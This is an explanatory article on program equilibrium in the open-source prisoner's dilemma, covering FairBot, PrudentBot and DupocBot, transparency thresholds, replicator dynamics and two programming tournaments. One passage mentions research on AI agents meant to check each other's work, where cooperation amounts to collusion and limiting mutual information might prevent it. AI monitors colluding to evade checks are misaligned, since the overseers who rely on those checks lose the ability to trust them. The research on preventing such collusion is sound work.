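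The eight programs include CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot, which plays whatever move its opponent plays against CooperateBot. PrudentBot is not among them. The belief gives the actual opponent the most weight, and other programs less weight the more they differ from it. One version measures the difference between two programs by how many of the eight opponents they treat differently. The other uses the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer program.

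A temperature setting controls how blurred the belief is. For example, with the behavioural measure and a temperature of 2, a program facing DupocBot receives a belief that assigns a probability of about 0.38 to DupocBot and 0.08 to DefectBot. DupocBot's counterpart in this model would cooperate with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, out of eight programs. These three have a combined probability of 0.55 when the opponent is DupocBot and 0.15 when it is DefectBot. At caution 0.5, DupocBot's counterpart cooperates with its own kind and defects against DefectBot, but at caution 0.6 it defects against both.

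DupocBot's counterpart can be exploited, unlike DupocBot itself, because it proves something about each candidate on the list, and the real opponent may not be one of the programs that count in favour of cooperation. If the belief contains no information, each of the eight programs has probability 1/8, and the three acceptable programs have a total probability of 0.375. At caution 0.2, the counterpart then cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, which gets 3 while the counterpart gets -1.

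The experiment measures how much information programs need before mutual cooperation becomes stable. The transparency level, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. It is 0 if the belief contains no information and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so at t = 0.48 the belief removes 1.44 bits on average. Duclaux and colleagues varied t in steps of 0.01 and calculated every equilibrium among the eight programs at each step and caution level. The table shows the lowest transparency at which they found an equilibrium where mutual cooperation is certain.

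| Caution α | Behavioural measure | Code measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. At caution 0.8 with the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, while at 0.48 full cooperation is also an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, as it does with fully visible code. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs become more common. All of them reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, they ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where the programs' shares of the population kept cycling.

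More cautious programs need more information because they don't cooperate when the total probability of unacceptable programs is too high. At caution 1, any nonzero probability of an unacceptable program prevents cooperation, so cooperation requires full transparency.

A theorem in the same paper shows that players need some information about each other's programs to cooperate. Suppose each player can always replace their program with another that takes whichever action they want and looks the same to the opponent. The opponent then cannot punish a switch to defection, and the only stable outcome is mutual defection, as in the ordinary one-shot game. The theorem interests Duclaux and colleagues because they study AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Cooperation between such agents would be collusion, and limiting what they know about each other might prevent it.

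The exact thresholds depend on the choice of the eight programs and on the assumption that the short proofs in the open question about budgets do not exist. If those proofs exist, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but at some caution levels cooperation also appears at low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns.

The experiment looks for stable pairs of programs and does not score a program against a fixed population. When choosing a program to face a fixed population, the kind of information it has about its opponents matters as much as the amount. FairBot only has to distinguish programs that will cooperate with it from those that won't, so it can treat CooperateBot and another FairBot alike. PrudentBot also has to tell CooperateBot from FairBot. Suppose the player's program can recognise DefectBot but cannot tell CooperateBot from FairBot, while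 FairBot can still read the player's code. The program must then treat the two alike. It scores 2c + 2f by cooperating with both and 3c by defecting against both, so it should cooperate whenever 2f exceeds c.

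## When higher-scoring programs become more common

The shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have stayed fixed so far. If programmers copy the programs that score well, the shares change, and so does every program's expected score. PrudentBot might then lose its advantage by making CooperateBots rare.

Replicator dynamics is the standard model of this process. A program's share grows when it scores above the population average and shrinks when it scores below. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list learning, copying and inheritance among the ways a successful strategy might spread. For a program with share x and expected score E in a population whose average score is Ē, the equation is

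rate of change of x = x × (E - Ē).

The share of a program that scores 0.1 above the average grows by about 10% per unit of time, where the length of the unit is arbitrary. The ratio between two programs' shares grows at a rate equal to the difference between their scores, so the average doesn't affect it. In this model, the population is so large that chance has no effect, and a program that starts with no share never appears.

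### Why DefectBot dies out

With three types, CooperateBot scores 2 - 3d, DefectBot scores 3c and FairBot scores 2 - 2d. DefectBot eventually disappears from any starting population that includes all three, even if it does best at first. The proof has four steps:

1. FairBot outscores CooperateBot by d. The ratio f/c therefore rises for as long as any DefectBots remain.
2. FairBot outscores DefectBot by 2f - c, which is positive once f/c exceeds one half.
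3. Suppose f/c never exceeded one half. DefectBot would then always have the highest score, or share it, so d would never fall. By step 1, f/c would keep growing at a rate of at least the starting value of d, and it would eventually pass one half after all.
4. Once f/c has passed one half, it stays above it. FairBot then has the highest score, and DefectBot's share shrinks towards zero.

For example, in a population with c = 0.7, d = 0.1 and f = 0.2, DefectBot starts with the highest score, 2.1, compared with 1.8 for FairBot and 1.7 for CooperateBot.

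| Stage | c | d | f | CooperateBot's score | DefectBot's score | FairBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| FairBot catches up with DefectBot | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| DefectBot's share peaks | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| End | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 2.00 |

DefectBot more than doubles its share, mostly by displacing CooperateBot. But it depends on CooperateBots for its points, so as they become rarer, its score falls below FairBot's and then below the average.

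The quantity (c + d)/f - 2 ln(c/f), where ln is the natural logarithm, stays constant as the shares change. It equals about 1.49 at the start, so setting d to 0 and solving for c/f gives the final shares in the table.

FairBots may start to replace DefectBot only very late. Starting from c = 0.7, d = 0.29 and f = 0.01, DefectBot climbs to almost 99% of the population before its share begins to fall, and by then FairBots make up about 1.2%. FairBots can recover from such a low share only by meeting one another. In a real population of 100 programs, the one remaining FairBot would have no other FairBot to meet, so DefectBot would win. The result for large populations therefore holds only if enough FairBots survive the period in which DefectBot does well.

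### How FairBots shelter CooperateBots

Once the DefectBots are gone, FairBot and CooperateBot both score 2 against everyone they meet, so any mixture of the two keeps the same proportions. CooperateBot has survived even though any DefectBot could exploit it.

In a mixture of CooperateBots and FairBots, the FairBots can keep DefectBot from spreading. A lone DefectBot scores 3 against each CooperateBot and 0 against each FairBot, so it averages 3c, where c is the share of CooperateBots. The residents score 2, so DefectBot can spread only if c is above two thirds. The general limit on c is (R - P)/(T - P), which falls to 40% if T is 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, and is one half with Critch's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

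The scores don't prevent c from crossing this limit. In a finite population, the numbers of two programs with equal scores still change by chance, which is called drift. Some programmers might also switch from FairBot to CooperateBot because it is simpler and seems to do just as well. The next table shows what happens when DefectBots then enter as 1% of the population.

| CooperateBots before the entry | Highest share DefectBot reaches | CooperateBots afterwards |
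|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 70% | 1.9% | 61% |
| 80% | 19% | 44% |
| 95% | 89% | 0.1% |

In each row, the DefectBots eventually die out and leave fewer CooperateBots than before. Regular arrivals of a few DefectBots counteract drift because they hurt CooperateBots more than FairBots. Long periods without DefectBots are more dangerous because CooperateBots have time to become very common. If drift removes the last FairBot, the next DefectBot takes over the population, and nothing in the three-type model can displace it.

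A player choosing a program for such a population has good reason to submit PrudentBot. With the final shares from the example, c = 0.40 and f = 0.60, PrudentBot would score 2.40 and FairBot 2. PrudentBot's lead could reach two thirds of a point before DefectBots began to spread.

### Eight programs and 1,000 random starts

Duclaux and colleagues studied the same process with eight programs and fully visible code. The right-hand column shows what each program would score if all eight were equally common, calculated from their match results.

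| Program | Rule | Score in an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates with it | 1.88 |
| TitForTatBot | Copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot | 1.63 |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1.38 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 0.88 |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects against it | 0.88 |
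| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent passes one of two cooperation tests | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 0.75 |
| DBot | Plays the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot | 0 |

DefectBot starts below this mixture's average score of 1.03. It can exploit only CooperateBot and DBot, and DBot scores so low that it soon becomes rare.

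Before simulating any populations, the researchers computed the equilibria in which each player picks a program at random with fixed probabilities. They found 21 extreme equilibria, which can be mixed to produce all the others. These fall into three separate groups, called components.

| Component | Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
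| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 16 fully cooperative equilibria come from four strategies, any of which can be paired with any other or with itself. They are:

- DupocBot alone
- two thirds CooperateBot and one third DupocBot
- two thirds TitForTatBot and one third DupocBot
- two thirds CooperateBot, two ninths TitForTatBot and one ninth DupocBot.

CooperateBot's share stops at two thirds because DefectBot would score more than 2 beyond that point. TitForTatBot has a similar limit because OBot can exploit it. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects in return because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least one ninth.

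The partly cooperative equilibrium is one half CooperateBot, one third OBot and one sixth EBot. In the full-defection component, players use DefectBot alone or mix it with up to one third OBot.

An equilibrium analysis cannot determine which component a population will reach. Duclaux and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible combination of shares equally likely, and ran replicator dynamics on each. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. The programs that remained varied:

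| Programs remaining | Runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

CooperateBot survived in 962 runs, which fits the sheltering effect in the three-type model. DupocBot survived in all of them, with a final share of at least 15%. For the other programs, survival is a weak condition because it only required a share of at least one in a million.

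The 95% confidence interval for the proportion of starts that lead to full cooperation runs from 99.6% to 100%. This interval accounts only for chance in drawing the starts, not for the choice of programs or the assumption that all combinations of shares are equally likely. The starts were not all favourable to DupocBot, since with eight programs and shares drawn this way, about 7% of starts should give it less than 1% of the population.

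### How robust the cooperative result is

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the runs with different sets of programs. They also reversed the assumption about proof length, which is an open question, and repeated the runs with DupocBot finding the proofs it needs to cooperate with DBot and EBot.

| Version | Starts that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CupodBot | 100% |
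| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten programs, adding two "trolls" | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs, adding the trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID | 100% |
| The original eight, if the short proofs exist | 95.9% |

One of the trolls, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with every program except an exact copy of DupocBot. DefectBot gets 3 from it and DupocBot gets 0, so DupocTrollBot can make DupocBot very rare before disappearing itself. Adding CIMCIC solves this problem because it makes the same moves as DupocBot against the original eight programs, but its code is different, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot in every run of the twelve-program version. DIMDID is CIMCIC with the two moves swapped, so it defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's.

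After a billion units of time, 23 populations in the ten-program version and 41 in the version with short proofs were still at full defection. DupocBot can invade such populations, but only extremely slowly. If its share is f and almost everyone else defects, it scores about 2f, so it needs roughly 1/(2f) units of time to become common. At a share of one in a billion, that is 500 million units. The equations allow a share that small, but in a population of thousands of programs DupocBot would already be extinct, so the percentages in the table may be too high for populations of realistic size.

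None of these runs included PrudentBot. EBot is the closest substitute, since it also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot and exploits CooperateBot. But EBot cooperates with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and OBot while they defect against it. Against a final population of CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot, EBot would score 4c - 1, where c is the share of CooperateBots. That is above 2 only if c is more than three quarters. EBot's disappearance is therefore weak evidence of how PrudentBot would have done.

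TitForTatBot's survival could make it harder for PrudentBot to spread. TitForTatBot is the level 1 program in the pseudo tit-for-tat series proposed under LaVictoire's post, so it defects against PrudentBot. When PrudentBot is absent, TitForTatBot's CooperateBot test does not lower its score in the final populations, so selection does not remove it. If c, f and t are the shares of CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot in those populations, a PrudentBot with unlimited proof search would score 3c + 2f and would spread only if c were more than 2t. A PrudentBot with the same proof budget as DupocBot might also fail to reach mutual cooperation with DupocBot, and would then need c above two thirds to spread.

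### What PrudentBot does to the population

Suppose a population has only CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and a share p of PrudentBots with unlimited proof search. The expected scores are:

- CooperateBot: 2c - d + 2f - p
- DefectBot: 3c
- FairBot: 2c + 2f + 2p
- PrudentBot: 3c + 2f + 2p

PrudentBot never scores below any of the others, so its share never falls. It outscores DefectBot by 2(f + p) and CooperateBot by c + d + 3p. Both leads stay at least twice PrudentBot's starting share, so DefectBot and CooperateBot always die out, leaving only FairBots and PrudentBots, which all score 2.

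Adding PrudentBots removes DefectBot faster than FairBots can alone. In the earlier example with c = 0.7, d = 0.1 and f = 0.2, suppose PrudentBots replace a quarter of the FairBots. DefectBot still grows at first, because its score of 2.1 is above the average of 1.69. But PrudentBot scores 2.5 and grows much faster. DefectBot's share peaks at about 15% instead of 24%, and the final population is about 60% PrudentBots.

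Once the DefectBots are gone, PrudentBot scores 2 + c and FairBot scores 2. PrudentBot's ratio to FairBot grows at rate c, while CooperateBot's ratio to FairBot shrinks at rate 3p. As a result, (c + 3p)/f stays constant, which determines how many PrudentBots there will be at the end.

The earlier example ended with a population of 40% CooperateBots and 60% FairBots, all scoring 2. If PrudentBots then enter as 1% of the population, they score about 2.39 at first. Their score falls to 2 as the CooperateBots disappear, and the population settles at about 19% PrudentBots and 81% FairBots. FairBots gain more of the vacated share than PrudentBots do because they start out far more numerous.

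PrudentBot therefore gains only temporarily from exploiting CooperateBots, but the exploitation has a lasting effect on the population. DefectBot cannot invade a mixture of FairBots and PrudentBots, because it scores 0 against both. CooperateBots cannot build up to the two-thirds limit either, because a CooperateBot that enters scores 2 - 3p, or about 1.43 when PrudentBots make up 19% of the population (p = 0.19).

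This protection lasts only while there are PrudentBots. Without any CooperateBots to exploit, PrudentBot and FairBot score the same, so drift can remove the PrudentBots. CooperateBots could then become more common through drift, as before. But if even a few PrudentBots remain, or somebody reintroduces them, their share starts to grow again as soon as CooperateBots appear.

### A parallel in the repeated game

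Biologists and economists have studied a similar process in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players cannot read each other's code but can respond to earlier moves. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, the usual starting point is three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. These correspond roughly to CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot.

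Defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators can replace one another in a cycle. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* models a population of 100 players. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a player with no advantage. Unconditional cooperators then replace the tit-for-tat players, and defectors replace the cooperators.

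Unconditional cooperators have a stronger position here than in the open-source game, where CooperateBot can only tie with FairBot. Players here sometimes make a move by mistake, and one mistake between two tit-for-tat players can start a long series of retaliations. Unconditional cooperators don't retaliate, so they avoid this and outscore tit-for-tat.

A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift interrupts the cycle in much the way PrudentBot does. It repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it succeeded unexpectedly in long evolutionary simulations. They gave two reasons, which both follow from the rule:

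- It corrects mistakes. If one of two such players defects by accident, it earns T and defects again, while the other earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation.
- It exploits unconditional cooperators. After one accidental defection it earns T, so it keeps defecting until another mistake changes its move.

Nowak and Sigmund argue that this second property keeps unconditional cooperators from undermining the population and so inviting defectors. PrudentBot provides the same indirect benefit, but win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators less fully. If mistakes are rare and the game is long, it defects against them about half the time. With the standard payoffs, it averages 2.5 per round and the cooperator averages 0.5, whereas PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, which gets -1.

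Win-stay, lose-shift also lacks PrudentBot's protection against defectors. Against a player who always defects, it loses every round, so it switches every round and cooperates half the time. With payoffs of about 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* gives calculated scores of 0.504 for win-stay, lose-shift and 2.999 for the defector. Two win-stay, lose-shift players score 2.995 each, so defectors do slightly better in any mixture of the two. With the standard payoffs, the defector would average only 1.5 against win-stay, lose-shift, less than the 2 for mutual cooperation, and could not invade. PrudentBot withstands DefectBot whenever the payoff for mutual cooperation is greater than the payoff for mutual defection.

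Later work suggests that unconditional cooperators can survive even when other strategies exploit them. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, where players take turns to move, strategies that always cooperate coexist with tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and a strategy called Forgiver. The paper also cites a proof that no strategy in the simultaneous game can resist every indirect invasion if the set of possible strategies is unrestricted. In an indirect invasion, a harmless newcomer spreads and then lets a harmful one invade. FairBot is vulnerable in this way to CooperateBots followed by DefectBots.

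### When reading code has a cost

CooperateBots can also coexist with PrudentBots in the open-source game if analysing an opponent's code reduces a program's payoff. In this model, the reduction per match is a for FairBot and a larger amount, b, for PrudentBot, because PrudentBot has more to prove. The reduction is zero for CooperateBot and DefectBot.

Even a small penalty *a* breaks FairBot's tie with CooperateBot. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBot gets the same 2 points per match without losing *a*, so it spreads. Two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium, because either player would do better by switching to CooperateBot.

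When higher-scoring programs become more common and there are no PrudentBots, almost every starting population ends up as all DefectBots. FairBot gains on CooperateBot only while the share of DefectBots is above a. Otherwise, CooperateBots increase until there are enough of them for DefectBot to invade. All three types score the same in only one mixture, c = 2/3 - a, d = a and f = 1/3, and any small disturbance to it grows.

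FairBots cannot easily return to a population of DefectBots. When they make up a small share f of the population, they score 2f - a, which is negative if f is below a/2. With a = 0.03, they need more than 1.5% of the population to spread, whereas without costs any positive share was enough. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general rule that a population is stable if its strategy is the only best reply to itself, and costs make this true of DefectBot.

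PrudentBot changes the outcome because it gives CooperateBots something to fear other than DefectBots. Without DefectBots, the scores after costs are:

- CooperateBot: 2 - 3p
- FairBot: 2 - a
- PrudentBot: 2 + c - b

Setting the first two scores equal gives p = a/3, and setting the last two equal gives c = b - a. FairBots make up the remaining 1 - b + 2a/3 of the population. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.06, the equilibrium is 3% CooperateBots, 96% FairBots and 1% PrudentBots. Each of these programs scores 1.97, while a DefectBot would score 0.09.

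CooperateBots lose no points to analysis, but they score 3 points less against a PrudentBot than against a FairBot. PrudentBots make up for the points they lose to their additional test with the points they gain from CooperateBots. With other payoffs, PrudentBot's share is a/(R - S) and CooperateBot's is (b - a)/(T - R). The next table uses the standard payoffs.

| a | b | CooperateBots | FairBots | PrudentBots | Score of all three | DefectBot's score |
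|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% | 98.7% | 0.3% | 1.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 3% | 96% | 1% | 1.97 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 10% | 86.7% | 3.3% | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 1.97 | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 1.97 | 2.16 |

Increasing the penalty for running PrudentBot raises CooperateBot's share rather than reducing PrudentBot's, because more CooperateBots are needed to offset the penalty. In the last row, there are so many CooperateBots that DefectBot can invade, which happens when b - a is more than about two thirds of a point. This could matter for a PrudentBot with a limited proof budget, since searching through much longer proofs in the DefectBot test might take a lot of computation.

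At this equilibrium, a player gains nothing by choosing one of the three programs over another. Away from equilibrium, PrudentBot is better than FairBot whenever c exceeds b - a. But selection tends to remove the surplus of CooperateBots that would make PrudentBot the better choice.

### Whether the equilibrium with costs is stable

CooperateBot's share of the population grows relative to FairBot's, PrudentBot's grows relative to CooperateBot's, and FairBot's grows relative to PrudentBot's once there are few CooperateBots left. This cycle has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, for which Hofbauer and Sigmund give a simple stability test.

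The test starts from the table of payoffs after costs. Subtracting a constant from every entry in a column does not affect replicator dynamics, so each column can be shifted to put 0 on the diagonal. With the programs in the order CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot, the result is:

| | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | a | -(R - S - b) |
| **FairBot** | -a | 0 | b - a |
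| **PrudentBot** | T - R - b | -(b - a) | 0 |

The equilibrium is stable if the determinant of this table is positive. If it is negative, the population spirals outwards, away from the equilibrium. The determinant is

a(b - a)(T + S - 2R).

Since a and b - a are positive, the sign depends only on whether the total points from an exploitative match, T + S, exceed those from mutual cooperation, 2R. With the standard payoffs, T + S is 2 and 2R is 4, so the population spirals outwards, as it would with Critch's and Oesterheld's payoffs. If T were 5, the two totals would be equal and the population would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With T above 5, it would spiral inwards.

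The outward spiral is slow when costs are small. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.06, a small disturbance takes about 214 units of time to complete a cycle and grows by about 7% per cycle. For most of a large cycle, nearly all the programs are FairBots. CooperateBots slowly increase, PrudentBots then multiply by exploiting them, and FairBots replace the PrudentBots when the CooperateBots are nearly gone.

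In a finite population, the swings could eventually remove CooperateBot or PrudentBot altogether. Losing PrudentBot would be worse, because CooperateBots would then spread unchecked and DefectBots could invade. A small inflow of new programs prevents either loss. In the same example, the equilibrium becomes stable if newcomers of each of the three types arrive at a rate of about five per million existing programs per unit of time. The inflow steadies the shares because it increases a rare program's numbers by a larger proportion.

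## What tournaments between submitted programs have shown

Tournaments show which programs people write, whereas the populations in the worked examples so far are invented and the simulated ones started from random shares. In the best documented tournament, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code.

### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran this tournament on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Each entry was a Scheme function that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once. A program that crashed, ran out of time or returned anything other than C or D got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The winner received half a bitcoin.

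The payoffs T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same as Critch's. These payoffs reward conditional cooperation less than the standard ones do.

According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs chose their moves at random, with Sy's defecting 80% of the time and the other two half the time. The entry named CooperateBot scored 24, and two identical programs scored 26 and 28.

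The comments on the results identify the behaviour of many of the 21 entries:

| Behaviour | Entries |
|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 3 |
| Always defected in practice (selbram's program) | 1 |
| Chose at random | 4 |
| Cooperated only with the three CooperateBots (Quinn's program) | 1 |
| Other programs, most or all of which reacted to the opponent's code or to a trial run of it | 12 |

Selbram meant the program to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, but no opponent passed its check, so it acted as a DefectBot. None of the programs that entrants described searched for proofs, so the tournament had no known FairBot or PrudentBot.

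The three CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. Each got 2 points from every opponent that cooperated and 0 from the rest, so 12, 13 and 14 of their 20 opponents cooperated, respectively. Opponents exploited them in the other 21 of 60 matches, or 35%, counting any failures to answer as defections.

Selbram's and Sy's programs exploited all three CooperateBots, and HonoreDB's was designed to do the same. The two coin-flipping programs would each exploit a given CooperateBot half the time. These five should account for about four of the seven opponents that exploited a typical CooperateBot. The comments do not identify the others.

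### Why ignoring the code did well

Luck explains part of the result. Sy's program would normally cooperate with 4 of 20 opponents, but in the official run it cooperated only with selbram's. A program that defects 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of defecting in at least 19 of 20 matches. Sy's score of 39 also implies that ten opponents cooperated with it.

One commenter reran the tournament 100 times. Under its payoffs, a program that always gives a valid answer scores 20 points, plus 2 for each opponent that cooperates with it, minus 1 for each opponent it cooperates with. If a program's own rate of cooperation is known, its mean score therefore gives the average number of opponents that cooperated with it. The last column converts the means to the standard payoffs.

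| Program | Official score | Mean score in reruns | Opponents it cooperated with | Opponents that cooperated with it | Mean with standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | 3 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | 0 | 8.1 | 24.2 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | about 4 | 9.5 | 24.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | about 10 | 11.2 | 23.7 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | about 10 | 11.0 | 23.0 |
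| The three CooperateBots | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 | 20 | 13.0 | 19.1 |

Quinn's and selbram's programs, which both examined their opponents, came first and second in the reruns, mainly by defecting. About five more opponents cooperated with the CooperateBots than with selbram's program, which gained the CooperateBots 10 points, but they lost 20 by cooperating with all 20 opponents. With the standard payoffs, they would have gained 15 points from those five opponents, still less than the loss.

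Randomising had no special advantage over defecting every time, but it did interfere with programs that tried to predict it. A program that simulates a coin-flipper gets the result of one flip, but the match uses another. Selbram explained that a random program could appear worth cooperating with in simulation and then defect. A coin-flipper and a program that copied its simulated move would each average 1.5 points when they played each other.

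Many of the more elaborate programs were also designed for the wrong opponents. BloodyShrimp, whose program came fourth in the reruns, wrote that entrants had overestimated how many programs would be complex and underestimated how many would be simple. Some programs failed to exploit simple opponents because they were designed to trick complex ones.

Some programs also did worse because of programming errors. Nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's standard command for running code. The last-placed program searched for words such as "quine" and "eval" in its opponent's code, and as a result cooperated with DefectBot. Another entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it unchanged.

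### What PrudentBot might have scored

Two entries were somewhat related to PrudentBot's design. HonoreDB's program ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise imitated the opponent. It scored only 23, with a mean of 26.4 in the reruns. It ran out of time against Quinn's program and cooperated with selbram's, which defected. PrudentBot would avoid cooperating with a defector like selbram's because it relies on proofs instead of trial runs.

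Nshepperd's program originally had a DefectBot test as well. Nshepperd removed it because exploiting CooperateBots would make some other programs defect, but called the removal a bad idea after learning that three people had submitted CooperateBot.

The published scores are not enough to calculate exactly what an ideal PrudentBot would have scored, but they do allow a lower limit. Suppose it replaced selbram's program, found its proofs instantly and played under the tournament's payoffs:

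- It would exploit the three CooperateBots for 9 points.
- It could not prove that the three highest-scoring random programs would cooperate, so it would defect and average 5.4 points against them in total.
- It would get 1 point from mutual defection with Quinn's program.
- It would get at least 1 point from each of the other 13 programs, because it never cooperates with a defector.

PrudentBot's total would be at least 28.4 points. Quinn's mean would stay at 37.1, because Quinn's program would get 1 point from PrudentBot, as it did from selbram's program. To catch up, PrudentBot would need about 8.7 more points from the 13 remaining programs, with 1 point for each mutual cooperation and 2 for each successful exploitation.

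Selbram's program gained 7.75 points above the same minimum by always defecting. If PrudentBot could exploit the same opponents as often, mutual cooperation with one more opponent would put it just ahead of Quinn, at 37.15. That assumption is generous because some programs responded to particular words or to details of how a program copied its own code. Programs that cooperated only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot would also defect against PrudentBot.

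### The dispute over cooperating with CooperateBot

Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots only to trick other entries into trusting it. Quinn at first called the people who had submitted actual CooperateBots "trolls". One reply was that anyone who tries to trick others and wrongly guesses how they will respond has only themselves to blame. Another was that people often play for reasons other than winning, and a good entrant should allow for this when predicting what others will submit.

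The people who submitted CooperateBot tried to predict which opponents it would face. One read the discussion before the tournament and saw more interest in mutual cooperation than in exploitation. Another simulated the strategies discussed there, and CooperateBot did fairly well because many of those strategies tested whether their opponent would cooperate. A reader pointed out that this discussion could mislead, because people designing programs to exploit others had little reason to describe them publicly.

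Another commenter called cooperation with CooperateBot "utterly insane in context", but accepted that it could be a signal that sacrificed few points if CooperateBots were very rare. But opponents would know how little it sacrificed, so they should test how a program behaves in more difficult cases instead. This is a good objection to treating the signal as evidence of trustworthiness, and Quinn's program illustrates it. The signal could still raise a program's score if opponents used the simple test anyway.

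The reruns suggest that Quinn's trick may have raised his program's score. The program lost 3 points by cooperating with three CooperateBots, but gained 3.9 because about two more opponents cooperated with it than with selbram's program. The net gain of 0.9 points is only suggestive, because the two programs differed in other ways that could have affected their opponents. Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit.

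That delay was useful because there was a prize for first place. If an opponent failed to finish, Quinn's program still got 1 point, the same as for mutual defection, but the opponent got 0 instead of 1. This doesn't help a player who cares only about their own expected score. Several commenters objected that the prize had turned the prisoner's dilemma into a winner-take-all contest, which also rewards programs with highly variable scores.

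### A later tournament with repeated games

Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reports a later tournament for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. The programs could read and run each other's code, but they also played repeatedly, in matches of 1 to 100 games, and could see the earlier moves. The payoffs were again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the organiser divided each match's total by the number of games.

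The organiser disqualified 20 of the 62 submissions, many for errors in their code. Each of the remaining 42 programs played all the others and itself. If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 84.

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| The winning simulator | 85.5 |
| Second place | 80.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 66.2 |
| Average of all entries | 59.5 |
| DefectBot | 57.0 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 |

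The winning program, by an entrant called Multicore, simulated its opponent's current move and the opponent's next two moves if the program defected twice. It played tit-for-tat if the opponent would cooperate now but then defect twice, and defected otherwise. It therefore cooperated with opponents that would punish defection and exploited those that would not. PrudentBot's DefectBot test makes the same distinction less directly.

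The winner did not need to exploit CooperateBots. The field contained only two, so defecting against them contributed at most 2 points to its 5.4-point lead. CooperateBot came last because its opponents defected against it about half the time, with every match weighted equally. DefectBot came 26th, much lower than selbram's equivalent program did in 2013, because opponents could punish its earlier defections.

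Some entrants again judged opponents by the text of their code. One submission cooperated if the opponent's code contained `r = 1`, the command for cooperating. Multicore's program contains this text in a line that runs only after an error, so it could defect while that submission cooperated. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants looked for text that indicated cooperation.

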